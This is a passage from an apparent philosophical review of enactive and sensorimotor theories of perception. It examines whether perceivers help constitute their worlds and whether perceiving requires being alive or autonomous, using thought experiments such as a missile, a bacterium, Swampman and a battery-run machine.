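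Hutto and Myin go further than Noë in saying that basic perception has no content, so it cannot be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Noë objects that nothing would then show up for an animal without language, and it couldn't find out where its food was by looking. His objection seems too harsh, since a passage he quotes from their book describes basic minds as "intentionally directed", meaning directed at things. They disagree about whether an experience can be directed at something without presenting it as being a certain way. Noë thinks it cannot, so perception as he describes it still has something that Hutto and Myin would count as content.

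### What the perceiver brings forth

Noë's early answer to the question of what is enacted was cautious. In a passage from *Action in Perception* that Thompson quotes, Noë denies that the perceptual world depends on our biology to exist. He says that it exists *for us*, as something we have access to in this way, only given our biology. Thompson takes him to mean that the world is there anyway and that our skills shape how it appears.

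By 2021 Noë had moved partway towards Varela. He had always insisted that "we make experience, not the world", but he now thought the difference "not so great after all". He argued that experience is something we do in the situations we find ourselves in, and that doing it helps to make those situations what they are. By enacting ourselves we therefore alter the world and, "in that sense", make it. This is a qualified sense of "make", because altering a thing usually requires it to exist already.

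Thompson thinks Noë could have gone further, because the sensorimotor theory already implies that perceivers help to make what they perceive. His argument depends on invariants, the patterns that stay the same while a perceiver moves. For the psychologist James Gibson, who founded ecological psychology, an invariant is a structure in the light that reaches the animal. The animal reveals this structure and picks it up by moving, but contributes nothing to it, and it makes no difference whether the animal walks or is carried. In the sensorimotor theory, as Thompson reads it, the invariant belongs to the whole loop of movement and stimulation, so it doesn't exist without the movement. An object of perception is a stable pattern of this kind, so what counts as an object depends partly on the perceiver.

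Thompson's example of a straight line fits this less well than he suggests. O'Regan and Noë traced the line's invariance to its geometry, which would be the same without eyes. The geometry shows up in stimulation only when an eye moves, but Gibson said something similar about movement in general.

The theories do make different predictions about people who are moved passively. Thompson cites work by Mark Wexler in which people judged depth and shape differently when they changed the light reaching their eyes by moving themselves than when they were moved in the same way. This counts against Gibson as Thompson presents him. It also avoids a problem with the early experiments on seeing through the skin, in which the people who controlled the camera also got more views. But it doesn't show that perceivers help to constitute shapes. People could judge a shape differently because their brains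 use their motor commands as extra evidence about it, even if the shape exists independently of them.

### Colour and shape

Colour supports Thompson better. O'Regan and Noë explain the experience of red, too, by what happens when the eye moves. A yellowish pigment over the centre of the retina absorbs up to half of the short-wavelength light, so the light that reaches the receptors from a red patch has a different balance when you look straight at it than when you look to one side. The mix of receptors also changes. On their account, seeing red is being attuned to all these changes. Suppose, then, that a screen shows a patch as red whenever you look at it and as green whenever you look away. They therefore predict that, after enough practice, red in the centre of your view and green at the edge should look like the same colour. Nobody had done exactly this experiment when they wrote.

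Other laws of colour belong to surfaces. The philosopher Justin Broackes, whose colour vision is deficient, argued that a surface's colour is the way it changes the light as the surface, the viewer or the light source moves. These laws are the same for everybody, which helps to explain why people who confuse red and green in the laboratory often tell them apart in daily life. The laws that come from the eye differ between people, and far more between species. Because animals' colour vision varies so much, Thompson considers their colours incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for translating one animal's colours into another's. He concludes that an animal's sensorimotor capacities help to constitute the colours in its world.

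The variation in colour vision between species is good evidence that no single set of colours exists for every animal to represent. A realist could still say that surfaces have many ways of reflecting light and that each species detects some of them. To answer this, Thompson has to show that the grouping of surfaces into colours comes from the animal. That is plausible, since physically different surfaces can look the same colour to one species and different colours to another.

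Thompson extends the argument to shape. Philosophers have traditionally contrasted colour, whose appearance depends on perceivers, with shape, which things have regardless of who perceives them. Thompson and Varela rejected this contrast, arguing that the boundaries between regions for an animal depend on how its activity divides up its surroundings. They may be right about which boundaries matter to an animal, but a stone too wide for a gap will not go through it whichever animal pushes it, and nothing similar is true of colour.

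### Two readings of "bringing forth a world"

Thompson uses "world" to mean the setting in which things show up as near or hidden, useful or in the way, rather than the universe that physics describes, which has no foreground and background. He follows Di Paolo in distinguishing an ontological from an ontic reading of the claim that living beings bring forth a world. On the ontological reading, there is a field of present and absent things, with further possibilities beyond them, only because enaction opens it up. On the ontic reading, which concerns particular things, organisms and their surroundings shape each other materially. For example, animals build nests and dams, wear trails and change the chemistry of soil and water, which biologists call niche construction.

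Noë could have accepted the ontological claim in 2004. If a world is by definition something that shows up for somebody, it needs somebody to show up for. The ontic claim is a more substantial claim about biology, but a beaver builds its dam from trees it did not make. Thompson cites an argument by the philosopher Konrad Werner that a niche's parts and boundaries are what they are only because of what organisms do. This makes the niche depend on the beaver for more than its history, but it does not make the wood and the water depend on the beaver.

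Thompson also argues against the idea that there must be a world "offstage", as it is apart from every perceiver. He says we can talk only about the world we find ourselves in, and that physics itself is something people do within it. But he accepts that the cosmos contains our world. If it does, something existed before any perceiver, whether or not "world" is the right word for it. So his argument establishes only a world that is relative to perceivers, along with some real alteration of the surroundings.

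A perceiver-relative world may be enough for Varela's purposes. If we can specify what an animal deals with only by reference to the animal, its brain has no ready-made world to copy. But a defender of representation can reply that the brain represents relative facts, such as "within my reach" or "edible for me". Thompson's case for enacted worlds therefore doesn't refute representation, and the argument against representation needs other grounds, such as Varela's claim that a nervous system does not work by taking in instructions from outside.

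### The dispute over the word "enactive"

Netland finds two senses of "enaction" in the literature. In the broad sense, perception is enactive if it consists in action or depends on an ability to act, and O'Regan and Noë's theory clearly qualifies. In the narrow sense, which goes back to *The Embodied Mind*, agent and environment define each other. A theory that is enactive in this sense must also explain how a perceiver comes to exist and how its surroundings come to mean anything to it. The broad sense takes the perceiver and its meaningful surroundings for granted and requires only that action connect them.

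Hutto and Myin introduced the labels "autopoietic" and "sensorimotor" enactivism to set both views apart from their own. The philosopher Dave Ward helped establish this usage in 2017, when he and his colleagues introduced a journal issue that described "distinct but overlapping 'enactivisms'". In *What Is Enactivism?* (2026), he turns against it, arguing that calling any theory that emphasises sensorimotor loops "enactivism" ignores three commitments of *The Embodied Mind* (1991): that life and mind are continuous, that experience comes first, and that science and our understanding of ourselves should inform each other.

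Degenaar and O'Regan's theory is not enactive by Ward's standard, because it allows for perceivers that are not alive. Noë is harder to place, because he has given biology a role in perception that Degenaar and O'Regan reject. For that reason, Netland doesn't count him as a full representative of the sensorimotor theory.

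## Must a perceiver be autonomous or alive?

O'Regan and Noë's conditions for seeing don't require a perceiver to be alive. They mention in passing that a machine could have visual awareness if it met these conditions. In a 2005 article, which he revised as a chapter of *Mind in Life*, Thompson objects that their theory doesn't explain what makes something a perceiver or why a perceiver's experience feels like her own. He accepts much of the theory's account of how seeing differs from hearing, and wants to combine it with Varela's account of autonomy and with phenomenologists' descriptions of bodily experience.

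### The missile and the bacterium

If perceiving depends on sensorimotor knowledge, something must have that knowledge. Thompson argues that a system with sensors and motors counts as a knower only if it is autonomous in Varela's sense, meaning that it is a unit made of processes that depend on one another.

Varela's example is a bacterium looking for sugar. It tumbles until it faces a direction in which the sugar gets more concentrated, and then it swims forwards. Receptors in its membrane detect the sugar, and rotating flagella drive it along. Sensing and moving therefore form a loop, which helps keep the cell alive. Sucrose is in the water with or without bacteria, but it is food only for something whose metabolism can use it. The sugar therefore matters to the cell because of how the cell is organised.

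A missile guidance system also has a sensorimotor loop, and O'Regan and Noë wrote that it "has mastery over" the way its input depends on its movements. Thompson replies that this mastery exists only in an observer's description, because the system doesn't produce or maintain itself and so has no point of view of its own.

O'Regan and Noë give Thompson some support in their 2001 paper, where they say that mastery makes sense only in relation to a system's purpose and usual setting. If somebody used a missile guidance system for a fairground ride, it might need to lunge and brake in ways that would be useless for chasing aircraft, and mastery would involve different laws. So whether the system has mastery depends on what people want it for, whereas nobody has to decide what a bacterium's swimming is for. But this difference concerns where purposes come from, and Thompson still needs a reason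 to think that a system can't perceive if somebody else gave it its purposes.

### The drill outside the window

Thompson's other objection is to Myin and O'Regan's 2002 claim that when someone is conscious of a thing, she is devoting all her capacities to it, and that this is why the experience is "for her". Thompson thinks this explains her access to the thing, but not why the experience is hers. When he grasps a bottle, he feels the bottle as something other than himself and the grasping as his own, without working out whose grasping it is. This is an example of pre-reflective bodily self-consciousness, the implicit awareness of oneself as the body that perceives and acts. Looking at your own hand is different, because the hand is then one of the things you perceive.

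Myin and O'Regan treated subjectivity as one of several features of experience. Thompson points out that their definitions of the other features already include it. They define an ongoing experience as one that seems to be "happening to me here, now", and a forcibly present one as one that imposes itself "upon me". If he is right, bodiliness and grabbiness cannot fully explain these features until someone explains the "me".

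One might answer that people aren't always aware of their own seeing, but are only poised to become aware of it. Thompson asks whether being poised feels like anything. If it doesn't, it is an unconscious disposition, and it is hard to see how that could account for an awareness we seem to have now. If it does, the theory has to explain that feeling too.

Thompson also complains that O'Regan and Noë tie consciousness too closely to attention. The philosopher Ned Block describes someone so absorbed in a conversation that she doesn't notice a drill rattling outside the window until, suddenly, she does. Block thinks she was conscious of the noise all along, although she had no access to it for thought or speech until she noticed it. O'Regan and Noë say she didn't hear the drill until then, even if her auditory system was responding to it. Thompson disagrees with both. He thinks she heard it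 implicitly, as a noise already pulling at her attention, and he cites Husserl's description of a soft sound whose pull grows as it gets louder. But he also thinks she had access to the noise, because she was able to use it and might already have been raising her voice over it.

The drill example doesn't settle the matter. When the woman notices the noise, she may feel that she has been hearing it for some time, but her brain could have produced that impression at that moment from a signal she had registered unconsciously. And even if she did hear the drill earlier, this shows only that there can be experience without attention, not that the experience already felt like hers.

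This objection also gives no reason to think that a perceiver must be alive. Thompson explains bodily self-consciousness by drawing on the philosopher Dorothée Legrand, who argues that it depends on a match between what someone intends to do, how her body moves, and what she senses as a result. Metabolism plays no part in this. Fingerhut, in *The Body and the Experience of Presence*, suggests that some notion of a self may make sense at the level of sensorimotor interaction, because we perceive ourselves along with our surroundings. O'Regan's theory may still need such a notion. Scarinzi (2014), in *How enactive is the dynamic sensorimotor account of raw feel?*, calls the theory only "semi-enactive", partly because it neglects the subjectivity of experience. But a sensorimotor theorist could try to add a notion of a self without appealing to biology.

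### Life as scaffolding

Degenaar and O'Regan accept that human perceivers are autonomous living things, and that this helps explain how they perceive. For example, an animal has to save energy, so it uses its muscles in only a few of the possible ways, which limits the sensorimotor contingencies it can become attuned to. But life could be needed to produce perception without being part of what perception is, just as builders may need scaffolding to put up a stone bridge, though the scaffolding isn't part of the bridge. Degenaar and O'Regan treat the sensorimotor theory as the default because it appeals to fewer processes, and they ask what it leaves unexplained.

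To test whether experience depends on autonomy, Degenaar and O'Regan use the philosopher Donald Davidson's thought experiment about Swampman, a creature that comes into existence by accident with a body just like a living person's. Swampman has no past in which to have shaped its own way of dealing with the world, but they think its experiences would be as vivid and real as anyone's. This is a good argument against making experience depend on a creature's history. However, Thompson defines autonomy by how a system is organised now. Swampman has a working metabolism and will die if it stops, so by that definition it is autonomous from the start.

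Degenaar and O'Regan also imagine an organism that has taken a drug and can no longer develop new perceptual skills. They see no good reason to deny that it has experience, so long as it keeps responding to its surroundings. But Di Paolo defines adaptivity as the capacity to regulate oneself when breakdown threatens, and an animal could have that capacity without being able to learn. Degenaar and O'Regan partly anticipate this answer by noting that the organism's senses would still help it maintain itself. They add that the same could be true of a robot that had to survive in a hostile environment. The robot is a better example than Swampman or the drugged organism because it is not alive.

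Degenaar and O'Regan discuss bodily self-consciousness only briefly. They see no reason to suppose that experiencing the world always requires experiencing one's body, and say they want to explain the experience of colour, not the experience of being a bodily subject who sees colour. Even if self-awareness were necessary, they think it might not require life, and they cite the philosopher Julian Kiverstein, who derives a first-person point of view from sensorimotor know-how. Netland objects that they have confused awareness of the body as an object with the sense of being a bodily subject. This is a little unfair, since they use the phrase "bodily subject" themselves, but he is right that they dismiss the idea without offering another description of what perceiving is like.

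### Two imagined systems

A missile is much less skilled than an animal and is also not alive, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. Degenaar and O'Regan therefore imagine two systems that separate skill from life. One is a living thing that has only a missile's sensorimotor skills. It gets nutrients only when it guides itself successfully, so its metabolism depends on those skills. The other is a machine with an enormous range of human skills. It walks and talks, responds to people's moods, shows signs of having moods of its own, and writes papers about the mystery of its consciousness. It runs on batteries and cannot repair itself, so it eventually wears out.

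According to Degenaar and O'Regan, the sensorimotor theory implies that the machine has experience and the living missile doesn't, whereas "autopoietic enactivism" implies the reverse. But autopoietic enactivism, as they define it, doesn't imply that the living missile has experience, because it holds only that autopoiesis is necessary for conscious experience, not that it is sufficient. Thompson does write, "Where there is life there is mind", but he ascribes only a basic kind of cognition to every living thing. As Fingerhut notes, Thompson requires more than self-regulation for conscious experience, such as the ability to form intentions about what one is conscious of. He could therefore say that the living missile makes sense of its surroundings, as a bacterium does, without being conscious of them.

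The two sides do disagree about the machine. It would describe its experiences, and we could distinguish between its conscious and unconscious responses much as we do with people. Degenaar and O'Regan argue that to deny that it perceives, we would have to find out whether it eats or otherwise maintains itself. Yet people learn to talk about perception without knowing anything about metabolism. Degenaar and O'Regan quote Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that an "inner process" needs outer criteria.

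In a note, they define a "zombie" as something that does everything we do but has no conscious experience, and the "living dead" as things that do everything we do without being organised as living things are. They consider zombies nonsensical, but think only experience will show whether the living dead are possible. Someone who thinks consciousness requires life would have to count the living dead as zombies. If they also reject zombies, they can't leave the question to experience and have to argue that the living dead are impossible too.

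This argument seriously challenges Varela's successors, who also deny that an exact duplicate of a conscious being could lack consciousness. But it works only if behaviour determines whether something is conscious. Block and the philosopher David Chalmers deny this, and Degenaar and O'Regan admit that they haven't shown it. Some readers will doubt that the machine could exist, because they think nothing could have such skills without being alive. Degenaar and O'Regan reply that life would then matter because it makes those skills possible, which is all they claim for it.

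### Netland's reply

Netland answers that his opponents are criticising the wrong claim. He says the enactive approach holds that perception consists partly in adaptive autonomy, and that metabolism is only one form of this. A perceiver could be autonomous through the organisation of its skills or its dealings with other people. Several of the approach's main proponents leave open whether an autonomous agent needs autopoiesis.

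Netland's reading has some basis in the article that started the dispute. Thompson distinguished the selfhood of a cell from that of an animal, whose nervous system ties its senses and movements together. He objects that the missile doesn't maintain a "sensorimotor identity". But he also objects that the missile doesn't produce itself or regulate its own boundary, and neither does the battery-run machine. Netland keeps the objection about sensorimotor identity and drops the demand for a self-produced boundary. Netland therefore defends a weaker claim than the one Degenaar and O'Regan attacked, and it no longer implies that a perceiver must be alive.

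Netland also denies that autonomy is a background condition, like scaffolding. He argues that a perceiver becomes and remains one by using its skills, so it can't exist before it uses them. He admits that this presupposes the enactive view of perception, so he defends that view by describing what perceiving is like. Things always appear in light of what the perceiver cares about. A footballer sees the ball as a chance to score, not merely as something she could kick. A cup may look like a welcome drink, or like a nuisance when you need the space for your papers.

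Degenaar and O'Regan had tried to account for this with action tendencies. A thirsty person is inclined to reach for a glass of water, and someone who sees a sad friend is inclined to comfort her. They suggest that these inclinations may be part of perceiving the glass as inviting or the friend as sad. Netland replies that they have left out the motive. Saying that I tend to comfort my friend when she is sad doesn't explain what about seeing her moves me to do it.

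This is a fair criticism of action tendencies as an explanation, and Degenaar and O'Regan acknowledge that they have no worked-out theory of the emotional side of perception. It is less clear that adaptive autonomy does better. It explains how something can be good or bad for a system that has to maintain itself, but comforting a friend contributes little to anyone's self-maintenance. Netland also cites studies in which mood affected how steep a slope looked and depression affected how people saw contrast. These findings show that mood influences perception, which Degenaar and O'Regan can accept without making mood part of what perception is.

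Fingerhut takes a more conciliatory view. He asks whether the moving body of the sensorimotor theory or the living body of the enactive approach explains why some experiences are more vivid than others. He thinks movement explains part of it, but vividness also seems to depend on an organism's needs and general well-being. He regards this as an amendment to the sensorimotor theory, and says someone would still have to show that changes in vividness accompany changes in how the body regulates itself.

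Netland accepts that we should judge by a thing's behaviour whether it perceives. He considers the objection that behaviour may reveal little about what perception is, just as the bright point in the sky from which we learn the word "Venus" reveals little about what Venus is. He doesn't think perception can be hidden behind behaviour in this way. He believes the behavioural test supports his own position, because we recognise other perceivers partly by seeing that things matter to them.

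The battery-run machine is difficult for Netland because it behaves as if things mattered to it. He first says that imitating a perceiver is not enough, since a machine designed to act like an organism differs from an organism whose existence is at stake. But he then says that if a machine behaved like a perceiver consistently and for long enough, we would need very good reasons to deny that it perceived, and that it would also meet the behavioural criteria for adaptive autonomy. If meeting those criteria is enough, Netland will agree with Degenaar and O'Regan about the machine, and adaptive autonomy adds nothing to the test. If it isn't enough, we have to look beyond the machine's behaviour to see whether its existence is really at stake, which is what Degenaar and O'Regan objected to.

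Netland also argues that because every known perceiver has been a living organism, "perception" loses its usual meaning when people apply it to anything else. But before aircraft, everything that flew by its own power was an animal, and being an animal isn't part of what it means to fly.

### The autonomy of habits

Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran have developed a position between the two sides, in which an agent's network of skills and habits is what has to maintain itself. Repeating a habit makes it stronger and easier to repeat, while an unpractised habit tends to fade. Habits also depend on one another, because one may set up the situation another needs. A large enough set can form a closed and precarious network, much as the chemical reactions in a cell do.

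Their example, as Netland reports it, is smoking. To light a cigarette, a smoker has to put it between her lips, find the lighter and get a flame, in the right order and the right way. Smoking doesn't help her to survive and may well shorten her life, so biological needs can't explain why one way of lighting a cigarette succeeds and another fails. But doing it properly maintains her way of life as a smoker. Her actions can therefore have meaning for her by sustaining her repertoire of skills as well as by helping to keep her alive.

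Grounding value in habits addresses a problem for any theory that derives all value from survival, since people care about many things that don't help them survive and some that endanger them. But what sustains a network of habits is not always what matters to the person. A smoker who wants to quit regards the habit as bad for her, yet lighting up still sustains it. Defenders could say that her wish to quit also belongs to the network, or that it comes from her life with other people, which Di Paolo and his colleagues treat as a further source of meaning.

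On this view, a battery-powered machine could still be a perceiver. If its skills supported one another and would be lost unless it kept using them, it could have sensorimotor autonomy without a metabolism. If its designers had fixed all its skills in advance, it would have no such autonomy, however well it talked. The living missile would have a metabolism, but its single skill would hardly amount to a network. Di Paolo suggested as early as 2003 that engineers might give robots "the mechanisms for acquiring a way of life", meaning habits, instead of life itself. Degenaar and O'Regan quote this approvingly and consider it similar to their own view that the relation between perception and metabolism is an open question.

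Degenaar and O'Regan still disagree with Di Paolo and his colleagues about machines with fixed skills. According to Degenaar and O'Regan, such a machine could perceive as long as its skills were rich enough and it could use them in thought and speech. For Di Paolo and his colleagues, it would also matter whether the skills kept one another going. This disagreement is much smaller than the one about whether a perceiver must be alive, and it would be easier to investigate, because skills that depend on one another should break down together when something disrupts a few of them.

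### Noë's position

Noë's *Action in Perception* has passages that suit both sides. In one that Degenaar and O'Regan quote, he sees no compelling reason to ascribe a mind to something whose sensorimotor repertoire is rigid and simple, but thinks that some primitive awareness becomes more plausible as the repertoire grows more complex. That agrees with their theory. On the next page, however, he calls living beings "potentially conscious" just because they are alive. He suggests that they have a kind of unity that could enable them to keep track of how stimulation varies with movement, and that a robot seems to lack this unity. He adds that he doesn't want to restrict consciousness to living things from the outset.

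Degenaar and O'Regan propose reconciling the two passages by locating the unity in a perceiver's skills, or in how it expresses them in thought, speech and action. That is possible, but Noë attributes the unity to being alive. He also leaves open whether life is more than scaffolding, because he says only that it makes keeping track of these patterns plausible. The book's claim that to perceive as we do "you must have a body like ours" doesn't settle whether a perceiver must be alive either, since on Fingerhut's reading the body matters in this theory for its form and the movements it allows, which a robot could in principle share.

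Noë's later books lean towards Thompson's view. According to Netland, *Out of Our Heads* (2009) and *Varieties of Presence* (2012) give biology the larger role that Degenaar and O'Regan reject.
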